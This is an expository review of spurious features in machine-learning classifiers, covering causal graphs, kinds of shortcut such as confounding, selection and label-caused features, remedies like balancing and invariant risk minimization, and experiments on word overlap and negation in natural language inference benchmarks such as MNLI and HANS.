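# Are all spurious features alike? Kinds of shortcut, their causal graphs and their effects on robustness

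## What a spurious feature is and how to read a causal graph

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" to a film review. It learns from labelled training examples by picking up features of the input, such as a colour or a word, that tend to occur with a particular label. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reliable basis for prediction on its own. Classifiers that depend on such features can score well on data like the training data and fail badly on data from other sources. Spurious features arise in different ways, and a remedy that works for one kind can do harm with another, but much of the research treats them as a single kind.

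### The arithmetic of a shortcut

The usual example of a spurious feature is the colour of the ground in photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a classifier can do well by relying on that colour, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce environments. An environment is one data source or condition with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. For example, 80% of the cows may stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, while cows look the same in both. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores which environment each example came from. It pools all the examples and picks the classifier with the smallest average error.

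Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to two bits of input in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* Their numbers can be applied to the cow example. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common. The animal's shape, which is the real signal, points to the right label in 75% of the photographs, because many are blurred. The ground points to the right label in 90%. Suppose also that the two err independently given the label, so that among photographs of cows, the ground misleads equally often whether or not the shape does. Multiplying the rates gives the share of photographs in each of the four combinations of right and wrong signals.

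| Shape points to | Ground points to | Share of training photographs | Share once the correlation is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| right label | right label | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| right label | wrong label | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| wrong label | right label | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| wrong label | wrong label | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The shape and the ground indicate different labels in 30% of the training photographs, and in those the ground is right three times out of four. The most accurate classifier therefore always predicts the label that the ground indicates, so it gives the same answers as a classifier that uses only the ground. The shape affects only how confident it should be. The odds in favour of its answer are 27 to 1 when the two cues agree and 3 to 1 when they conflict.

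This classifier has an in-distribution accuracy of 90%, which is its accuracy on new photographs of the same sort. If the correlation is reversed, so that the ground indicates the right label only 10% of the time, its accuracy falls to 10%. Accuracy on data whose distribution has changed in this or any other way is called out-of-distribution accuracy. A classifier that used only the shape would score 75% in both cases, but ordinary training will not produce it because its accuracy on the training data is 15 points lower.

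The reasoning so far assumes an ideal classifier, and trained networks come close to it. Arjovsky and colleagues built a version of the problem from handwritten digits, using the digit's colour in place of the ground. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in an environment where the link between colour and label was reversed.

Average accuracy can hide the failure even when nothing has changed. The photographs fall into four groups by animal and ground. The classifier that uses the ground gets every cow on grass and camel on sand right, and every cow on sand and camel on grass wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero. The classifier that uses shape has a worst-group accuracy of 75%.

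Full reversal is an extreme case, though. If the ground predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in the new environment, the shortcut would still be more accurate than the shape, and at 75% the two would be equally accurate. So the harm a spurious feature does depends on how much its correlation with the label will change, and we can't learn that from a single environment's data.

### Reading a causal graph

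Knowing what produced correlations helps us guess which ones will change. A causal graph is a diagram of these causes. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, in which the knob affects the gas level, the gas level and the igniter affect the flame, and the flame affects the meat.

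Interventions define what the arrows mean. Intervening on a variable means setting its value in a way that overrides its usual causes and leaves everything else in the system alone. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it has intervened on the flame. The knob no longer affects the flame, so the arrows into the flame are broken, but the flame still determines how the meat cooks. Digitally replacing a cow's pasture with sand is an intervention on the ground. It does not turn the cow into a camel, so the graph has no arrow from ground to animal, even if the two are strongly correlated.

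A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Every longer path consists of three basic patterns:

- A chain, A → M → B. The knob affects the flame by way of the gas level.
- A fork, A ← M → B. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and night light go together although neither affects the other.
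- A collider, A → M ← B, where two causes meet in a common effect.

The patterns differ in how they respond to conditioning, which means looking only at cases where a variable has a particular value. Conditioning selects cases without changing the variable, so it is not an intervention. In a chain or a fork, A and B are normally correlated, and conditioning on M removes the correlation. For example, among nights with the same phase of the moon, knowing the tide doesn't help predict the light.

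Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two variables, can create a correlation between them instead of removing one. *Causal Diagrams* (Greenland and Pearl, 2017) gives an example in which A and B are unrelated variables, each either 0 or 1, and C is their sum. Among the cases where C is 1, one of A and B must be 1 and the other 0, so A determines B and the two are perfectly correlated.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks a path. A collider also blocks a path, unless we condition on it or on any of its effects. Any other path is open. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent. An open path allows a correlation but doesn't guarantee one, because the effects along two open paths can cancel, as Greenland and Pearl point out.

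Whether the errors of shape and ground are independent given the label depends on the causal graph. They are independent if the kind of animal affects both the shape in the picture and the ground the photographer finds it on, because the label is then the middle of a fork and conditioning on it blocks the path between them. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls features related in this way "complementary". If shape and ground jointly determined the label, the label would be a collider, conditioning on it would make their errors dependent, and the percentages in the table would no longer follow.

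### How a feature comes to be correlated with a label

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) distinguishes three origins of spurious features. Its definition of spurious covers only attributes that do not cause the label, so it excludes a fourth origin, in which the feature is one of the label's causes.

Confounding corresponds to the fork, in which a common cause affects both the feature and the label. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three institutions. Technicians at different hospitals place a small metal token in slightly different parts of the picture, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. The hospital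 therefore links the token's position to the disease, and a network can use that position to guess how likely the disease is.

Selection is the collider because the feature and the label both affect which examples enter the data. A model can train only on the selected examples, so every data set is already conditioned on selection. If a picture archive mostly kept cows on grass and camels on sand because they looked typical, animal and background would be correlated in the archive even if they were independent in the world.

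A label-caused feature is one that the label produces. Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors can treat it with a drain, a tube that removes the air, which then shows up on later X-rays. A network that partly recognises the drain will score best on patients whose doctors have already found the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports this pattern, with an AUC (the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) of 0.85 on the subset with drains and 0.77 on the subset without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports a smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in a more recent vision-language model.

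The last case is the word "not" in a review. It changes the meaning of "good", so the graph has an arrow from "not" to the label. A second arrow runs from "good" to the label, so "not" does not determine the label by itself. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts "not" with the film title "Titanic". The title may go with positive reviews because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films, but it is an irrelevant feature because swapping it for another title would not change the true label. "Not" is a necessary feature because changing it often would.

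A strong correlation does not show which of these graphs produced it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) illustrates this with three versions of the coloured-digit data. Colour is correlated with the label in all three, but the correlation arises because the label produces the colour in one version, from confounding in another, and from selection in the third.

The causal graph alone does not determine which features are spurious, because that also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds, where the background is spurious because the classifier should go by the bird. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling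 introduces. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a random sample of photographs would contain that shortcut. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected, and a wider sample would weaken it.

### Four families of remedy

Data balancing resamples or reweights the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. In the cow and camel example, giving each photograph with the "wrong" ground nine times the weight of the others reduces the ground's agreement with the label to 50%. The best classifier then uses shape and scores 75% in either environment. Feature erasure removes the feature from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it turns each input into, so that a simple classifier cannot recover it. An independence penalty is an extra term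 in training that pushes the model's output to be independent of the feature, either over all the data (marginal) or among examples with the same label (conditional). It is often meant to achieve counterfactual invariance, meaning that the prediction would have been the same had the feature been different. The fourth family compares environments and keeps what is stable across them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, trains a representation on which the same classifier is meant to be best in every environment.

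The families of methods differ in the information they require. Balancing, erasure and penalties generally require someone to name the feature and record it for the training examples, while IRM needs only the division into environments. Some methods try to do without either. The overview in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) includes several that use a deliberately biased second model to find the likely shortcuts.

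### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Statisticians have a fairly clear definition. A correlation is spurious if it is not causal, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) traces that usage to a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon. Few people in machine learning use the word this way. Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and sorted 287 of them by the reason each gave for calling a correlation spurious. They found a causal definition in only 12, or 4%. Most of the others appealed to one or more of four standards:

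| A model should use only correlations that ... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| generalize to unseen data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| bear on the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
| do no social or ethical harm (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| a person would use for the same task (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |

The shares overlap because many papers use more than one standard. They also depend on the judgement of a few readers, and the search would have missed most papers that describe much the same problem only as "Clever Hans" effects or group robustness. The near absence of the causal definition matters more than the exact percentages. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no agreed formal definition of a shortcut.

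The hospital token fails all four standards, so it can be called spurious without specifying which one is meant. Other features fail only some of them. The brightness of the night has no effect on the tides, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable, and Bell and Wang grant that a model could predict tides from it fairly well. Generalizability is also hard to apply as a standard, because no correlation holds in every conceivable distribution. A correlation can only generalize to some range of conditions, and the papers rarely specify which.

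The ambiguity of "spurious" affects even how papers are classified. Bell and Wang list Joshi and colleagues under relevance, quoting their description of a feature that is irrelevant to the label. But Joshi and colleagues also apply the word to features like "not", which are relevant to the task, are used by human readers, and have a causal effect on the label. A statistician would not call the correlation between such a feature and the label spurious. Joshi and colleagues call these features spurious because they are not sufficient to determine the label. For example, a model that predicts a negative review whenever it sees "not" will be wrong about "not bad".

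## Whether every correlation between a word and a label is spurious

If "not" is spurious because it does not determine the label by itself, then so is almost any other word. "Amazing" does not determine whether a film review is positive, because the reviewer may have written "far from amazing" or meant the word sarcastically. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, so "amazing" has the same status as "Titanic".

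### The case for treating all words alike

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, each must have a 50% probability given any one word, so only combinations of words can predict the label. A competent speaker can understand "amazing" in contexts that reverse its usual effect, so they would not judge a review by that word alone. A model that does judge by it alone has learned how often reviewers use the word in praise, which it could learn without understanding the sentences.

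Their objection applies when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands how people express sentiment. They don't deny that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, or that a program for sorting reviews would benefit from using it.

To explain how such correlations get into data, they model the person who collects it. Suppose that in an unbiased pool, 100 positive and 100 negative reviews contain "amazing". The collector rejects two thirds of the negative ones because they seem odd. That leaves 100 positive and 33 negative, so 75% of the reviews containing "amazing" are now positive. In general, if the collector rejects a share r of the mismatched examples, the word appears with its favoured label with probability 1/(2 − r). This is a case of selection. The probability does not depend on the size of the data set, so collecting more data in the same way does not weaken the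 correlation and only makes it easier to detect.

The model leads to a statistical test of whether a word's labels are too uneven to be chance, given how often the word occurs. The team applied it to SNLI, a large data set for natural language inference. Each input is a pair of sentences, and the label records whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral), so an even split would give each label 33%. The threshold is strict because the test covers 28,000 words. One label's share must exceed about 57% for a word that occurs 100 times, but only about 36% for one that occurs 10,000 times. Earlier searches had concentrated on words with extreme shares, such as "nobody", which nearly always goes with contradiction. The test also flags common words that occur only slightly more often with one label, such as "for" and "to" with neutral and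 "there" with entailment.

These correlations matter only if models learn them. To check, the team gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly correlated with it to the 50 least correlated. The model gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. We would also expect a sensible model to favour the correlated label when a single word is its only evidence.

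### A grammar of restaurant reviews

Jacob Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* examines this view with a miniature language. Every review consists of a food, a copula (a linking verb such as "was" or "wasn't") and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The copula and the adjective together determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it. The text therefore causes the label, though Eisenstein notes that one could also treat the writer's opinion as the cause of the text.

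A parameter α sets how strongly food and sentiment are correlated. Praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.5, these are 37.5% and 12.5%. Half of all reviews are about pizza, and three quarters of those are positive. "Pizza" therefore predicts praise, although changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a review.

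Two more parameters govern the wording. β+ is the share of positive reviews that use a plain copula and a favourable adjective. The other positive reviews negate an unfavourable adjective, as in "wasn't disappointing". β− is the share of negative reviews that use a plain copula and an unfavourable adjective, and the others negate a favourable one. If half of the reviews are positive, three settings of these parameters give the following frequencies:

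| Wording | Sentiment | β+ = 0.9, β− = 0.9 | β+ = 0.9, β− = 0.1 | β+ = 0.5, β− = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| wasn't disappointing | positive | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| was disappointing | negative | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 5% | 45% | 25% |

When both parameters are 0.9, "was" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive. When β− drops to 0.1, the reviewers avoid harsh adjectives and complain that the food "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in positive and negative reviews, but 90% of the reviews with "was" are positive. When both parameters are 0.5, neither word predicts the label. In all three settings, though, changing either word reverses the sentiment.

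The food predicts the label without affecting it. When both parameters are 0.5, the copula and adjective affect the label, but neither predicts it alone. The uninformative-feature criterion, which requires that no single word predict the label, is therefore different from a causal criterion.

All three words satisfy the uninformative-feature criterion only if α is 0 and both β parameters are 0.5. Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues focus too narrowly on bias in the people who make the data as the cause of violations. In his grammar, the criterion is violated even if reviewers just negate less often than they affirm. A larger grammar adds more conditions of this kind, so he expects real data almost never to meet them all.

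Both kinds of correlation can fail to hold in new data. If the reviewers in another town prefer sushi and α becomes −0.5, a classifier that relies on the food falls from 75% accuracy to 25%. If reviewers start to negate half the time, a classifier that relies on the adjective falls from 90% to 50%. Gardner and colleagues are right that the adjective is unsafe on its own, and Eisenstein grants that the frequency of negation may vary between data sets. But while a classifier should ignore the food, it should still use the adjective, reading it together with the copula, which gives 100% accuracy in all three settings.

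### Why domain knowledge is indispensable

Counting words and labels is enough to check the uninformative-feature criterion, but nearly every word fails it, so it can't identify the correlations worth worrying about. Asking whether changing a word would change the label does separate "pizza" from "delicious", but counting can't provide the answer, which depends on an assumed causal graph. Eisenstein doubts that anyone can write a complete graph for a real language.

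Partial knowledge is easier to get. For example, replacing the actors' names in a film review should not change its sentiment, even if some actors tend to appear in better films. Stress tests and worst-group accuracy already depend on such knowledge, because someone has to decide which changes to test and which groups to compare. Eisenstein concludes that "spurious" has no meaningful definition without it. He advises researchers to focus on words that predict the label but, under a plausible causal model, do not affect it. He also expects these correlations to be the least stable, because how often things go together changes more easily than what words mean. For example, a different group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would probably still use "amazing" as praise.

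Eisenstein admits that neither criterion distinguishes the copula from the adjective. Both words affect the label in the grammar, and balancing the data can make either one uninformative. Yet most people would say that "delicious" carries the sentiment and "wasn't" merely reverses it, so they might want a model to link only "delicious" with praise. Negation words also prompted much of the early concern about shortcuts in language data, because they predicted contradiction in natural language inference. Treating the copula and the adjective differently requires some further principle. Eisenstein suggests that it might come from considering many tasks at once and preferring that each word directly affect only a few labels, but he does not work this out.

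### How far balancing can go

Even a data set in which no word predicts the label can contain shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A model can still score 100% by memorising the pairs, but it will then misclassify "not very good" and have no basis for classifying "good" alone. Recent studies also search for shortcuts beyond single words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) looks for predictive word pairs, and *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) looks for links between grammatical patterns and subject areas.

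Balancing pairs of words as well destroys the task. In the restaurant grammar, "wasn't disappointing" is always positive, so balancing it would mean mislabelling half of the reviews that contain it. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue more generally that if we balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, nothing remains to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough of the signal.

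Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that we should want it. Speakers leave most of the context unsaid, and listeners fill it in with defaults, for example that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These defaults have exceptions, but a model that lacked the defaults would be worse at understanding people. Schwartz and Stanovsky do want models to unlearn social stereotypes. They also recognise that a model can be far too confident when it applies a default. A classifier they tried was 99.99% sure that "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" was positive, apparently because of "great" or "surprise". They would rather it had declined to answer.

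Gardner and colleagues warn that attempts to balance data can also create new imbalances. One common method is to have people make small edits to existing examples and relabel them. Under strong simplifying assumptions, Gardner and colleagues show that, in practice, this makes a word uninformative only if the edits change the label half the time. Suppose 75% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and the editors reverse the sentiment of every review but leave "amazing" in place. Only 25% of the edited reviews containing the word are then positive, an equally strong correlation in the other direction. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and nearly every word in the edited set passed the statistical test. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews had much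 the same correlations as the originals.

Partial balancing can still help. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, had a language model write new SNLI examples and then discarded those with the features most strongly tied to a label. These features included single words, word pairs, sentence length and word overlap. The filter would have rejected about 85% of the examples, so they retrained the generator to avoid those features. They then trained BERT, an early language model, on filtered versions of both the original and the new data. Its accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on SNLI-hard, a test made of pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence. On the ordinary test it fell from 90.5% to 88.1%, which could reflect the loss of shortcuts, the loss of useful knowledge, or both.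 When they kept all the original data and only added filtered examples, accuracy rose less on SNLI-hard, to 81.8%, but did not fall on the ordinary test, where it was 90.7%.

### Estimating how much a word should count

Instead of making every word uninformative, one can try to give each word the weight it deserves. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, estimate how much the presence of a word changes the chance of a label when the rest of the text stays the same. They then train the classifier to match that estimate. Their figures for online comments, in data where 50% would mean no correlation, show how far the two measures can diverge:

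| Word | Toxic share of comments with the word | Estimated effect of the word, in points |
|---|---|---|
| guys | 58% | 0.1 |
| hate | 68% | 5.8 |
| racist | 75% | 14.6 |
| black | 69% | 12.9 |
| gay | 66% | 22.3 |

"Guys" is correlated with toxic comments but has almost no estimated effect, much like "pizza" in the grammar. "Gay" has the largest effect in the table. Bansal and Sharma suspect that this reflects bias in the annotators, because the word should not make a comment toxic. They base that judgement on their knowledge of the subject, not on the estimate, which supports Eisenstein's point.

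Their results don't clearly favour training towards the estimated effect over training towards an effect of zero. On film reviews that include a rating such as "8/10", ordinary training reached 89% accuracy overall but averaged only 56% across the four groups formed by rating and sentiment. Deleting the rating raised the group average to 77% but cut overall accuracy to 79%. Training towards the estimated effect kept overall accuracy at 89% and raised the group average to 63%. Training towards an effect of zero by the same method raised the group average further, to 68%, with the same overall accuracy.

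The estimates are shaky. Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent*, report that reviews containing "love" are 18.4 points more likely to be positive, but they estimate the word's effect at only 2.9 points. Many of the reviews use the word about a plot or a character rather than the film. The method assumes that any text could have occurred with or without the word. Frees and Pollack concede that this fails for long reviews, so the finding that the correlation overstates the word's effect is more credible than the estimated size of the gap.

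These figures don't show whether a particular model relies on a word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test this by rewriting inputs to remove a suspect pattern without changing the correct label. In natural language inference, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they found, and RoBERTa, a similar but better-trained model, on six. In two sets of film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns of sentiment words they could test. They had expected this, since sentiment words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures. The film result comes from a single training run of one model. The rewrites also preserved the sentiment, presumably by using other words of praise or blame, so a classifier that only counted favourable words and misread "far from amazing" could have passed the test.

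## Punctuation and word overlap in natural language inference

In Eisenstein's restaurant grammar, "pizza" and "delicious" both predict praise, but only "delicious" affects the label. Joshi and colleagues define two probabilities that measure this difference, then test whether the usual remedies work equally well for both kinds of feature. Their experiments use natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. One shortcut is a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to the data to predict a label. The other is word overlap, which was already in the data. When two sentences share nearly all their words, the first usually implies the second.

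The experiments date from 2022 and use BERT and RoBERTa, which are now far behind the best language models. The experiments are still the most direct comparison of the two kinds of feature in text.

### MNLI and HANS

The training data come from MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected its 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction, and describe the process in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed a crowdworker a sentence, the premise, and asked for three new sentences, the hypotheses. One had to be definitely correct given the premise (entailment), one possibly correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating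 cheese too much to abstain from dairy" form a neutral pair. Because the worker knew the label before writing the hypothesis, a "not" in the hypothesis can also be treated as an effect of the label.

Some pairs in MNLI have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 such pairs labelled entailment in the training set and only 261 with another label. A model that always answers "entailment" for these pairs is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can learn a rule about negation to handle them without giving up the overlap rule.

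McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which such rules fail half the time. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise. The set has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates, and covers three rules that a model might have learned:

| Rule: a premise implies ... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
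| any unbroken stretch of its words (subsequence) | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| any complete clause or phrase in it (constituent) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in many of these pairs. BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, got nearly all the entailments right but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%. Crowdworkers' accuracy was also only 76%, but it was about the same on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Larger models do better but still make errors. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got all the lexical-overlap non-entailments right but only 73.5% of the subsequence ones.

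### Necessity and sufficiency

The causal graph in Joshi and colleagues has a hidden common cause, such as the writer, with arrows to all the words of a text. Each word may also have an arrow to the label, as "not" does but "Titanic" doesn't. A word can therefore be correlated with the label through its own arrow, the common cause, or both. For example, negation helps determine whether two sentences contradict each other, and crowdworkers also tend to write contradictions by negating the premise.

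The paper distinguishes the two by what the label would have been if the feature had been different. Let x be the feature, w the rest of the text (the context) and y a label. Y(x) is the label the text would have with the feature, and Y(not x) the label it would have with something else in the feature's place.

- Probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(not x) ≠ y, given that the text has x, w and y )
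- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(x) = y, given that the text has w but neither x nor y )

PN measures how often the label changes when the feature is replaced with a random alternative that fits the context, in a text that has both the feature and the label. PS measures how often the label appears when the feature is added to a text that has neither. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Without "not" the contradiction disappears, so "not" has a high PN here. "The movie is brilliant" has a high PS for positive sentiment, because adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive.

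Both probabilities depend on the context. If the premise is that a woman was happy, the hypothesis that she angrily remarked "This will not work!" contradicts it with or without the "not". A film title can also matter, as in a review that puts a film on a similar level to "Titanic". Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each pair of feature and label. The spuriousness of a feature is defined as 1 − PS. Irrelevant and necessary features both have a low PS, but PN is low for irrelevant features and high for necessary ones.

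Strictly, every feature with a PS below 1 is spurious, which arguably includes every feature in natural language, as Gardner and colleagues had claimed. Joshi and colleagues therefore suggest treating a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high enough. They also disagree with Gardner's team about necessary features, which they think a model should use together with the rest of the text.

They estimated PN by having a language model fill in a blank where the feature had been and then labelling the results themselves. On 20 examples, PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for the exclamation marks. A sample that small is enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0 but not from 0.5. For PS, they relied on their knowledge of the task instead. Later work, such as *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024), automates estimates of both PN and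 PS for a classifier's learned features.

### Whether word overlap is really necessary

The argument that word overlap has a high PN rests on one worked example. The premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor", and the first hypothesis below follows from it. The other four each change one word. The last column, which is not in the original example, shows how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

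| Hypothesis | Label | Words shared with the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | entailment | 5 of 5 |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | neutral | 4 of 5 |
| The actor liked the doctor. | neutral | 4 of 5 |
| The actor paid the guard. | neutral | 4 of 5 |
| An actor paid the doctor. | entailment | 4 of 5 |

Joshi and colleagues reason that a random replacement word is rarely a synonym, so reducing the overlap will usually change the label. Overlap therefore has a high PN. However, it is not sufficient for entailment, because HANS contains many pairs with complete overlap and no entailment.

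However, all four edits reduce the overlap by the same amount but only three change the label, so whether the label changes depends on the meaning of the new word. Overlap also differs from "not" because it is calculated from all the words. The definition of PN requires changing a feature while leaving the rest of the text as it was, and nobody can do that with overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava, by contrast, call overlap logically independent of whether the premise implies the hypothesis. They reduce the overlap by rephrasing the text in ways meant to preserve the label. Of 100 accepted rewrites checked across all their features, 94 had kept the label. BERT's probability for entailment still fell by 11 to 15 points, depending on how they measured overlap.

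Both positions can be right because they involve different replacements. Changing the overlap usually changes the label if the new words are random ones that fit the sentence, but hardly ever does if they are paraphrases. The same is true of negation to some extent, since "The differential will stay the same" contradicts the premise without using "not". So whether a feature is necessary depends partly on what replaces it. But overlap is still tied to meaning in a way that exclamation marks are not, and the experiments test this contrast.

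### Two tests of the same shortcut

We can easily test whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature by changing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. This test doesn't work for a necessary feature, because changing it often changes the correct answer too. Instead, we can keep the feature fixed and vary the rest of the text so that the label changes, as HANS does for overlap.

Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with a second test of this sort. They took pairs from MNLI's development set, which is held out from training, where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. They then tested two models trained on MNLI, with these accuracies:

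| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI high overlap, entailment | MNLI high overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on word overlap when tested on HANS, but barely at all when tested on the MNLI pairs. The paper attributes this difference to the HANS non-entailments, which require grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice or adverbs like "probably". A model may fail on them because it never learned those constructions, so the HANS score doesn't separate reliance on overlap from ignorance of grammar.

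This is probably part of the answer, but a model that just failed to understand a sentence wouldn't be expected to answer "entailment" nearly every time. Unfamiliar grammar also can't explain all the errors. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT scored 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The grammar here is simple, and earlier work had shown that BERT learns the kind of syntactic information needed to tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI contains too little evidence of how that information affects inference.

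The two tests also differ in word overlap, which is always complete in HANS but only has to exceed 80% in the MNLI pairs. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, whose sentences are mostly simple descriptions of photographs. Its accuracy on non-entailments was 17.6% when the overlap was complete and 92.7% when it was at least 80% but not complete. For BERT the figures were 13.3% and 83.0%. The models seem to apply the shortcut mainly when every word matches, so a test with a cut-off at 80% will largely miss it. Rajaee and colleagues caution that SNLI's labels are noisy, especially for rare kinds of pair, but noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

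### Balancing

An irrelevant feature should be independent of the label once nothing else links the two, and balancing the data restores that independence. A necessary feature affects the label, so in general there is no such independence to restore. Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing can still help because it gives more weight to some combinations that are both rare and hard to learn, such as a positive review with a negation in it. But the model still has to use different knowledge for different values of the feature, so we shouldn't expect it to do equally well on all of them.

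To test this, they added "!!" to the end of the hypothesis in 25% of the MNLI examples, and arranged for 90% of those examples to be neutral. They then split the data into examples with and without the marks. For overlap, they compared pairs that share more than 80% of the hypothesis's words with pairs that share less than 20%. Within each group, they discarded examples until the three labels were equally common, so that the group no longer predicted the label. They trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both.

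A model trained on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did much worse on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label during training. High- and low-overlap pairs seem to require different skills. Inferring "It stayed cold for the entire week" from "It stayed cold for the whole week" requires recognizing a synonym, while inferring that someone who lives in the north of Canada lives somewhere cold requires some knowledge of geography.

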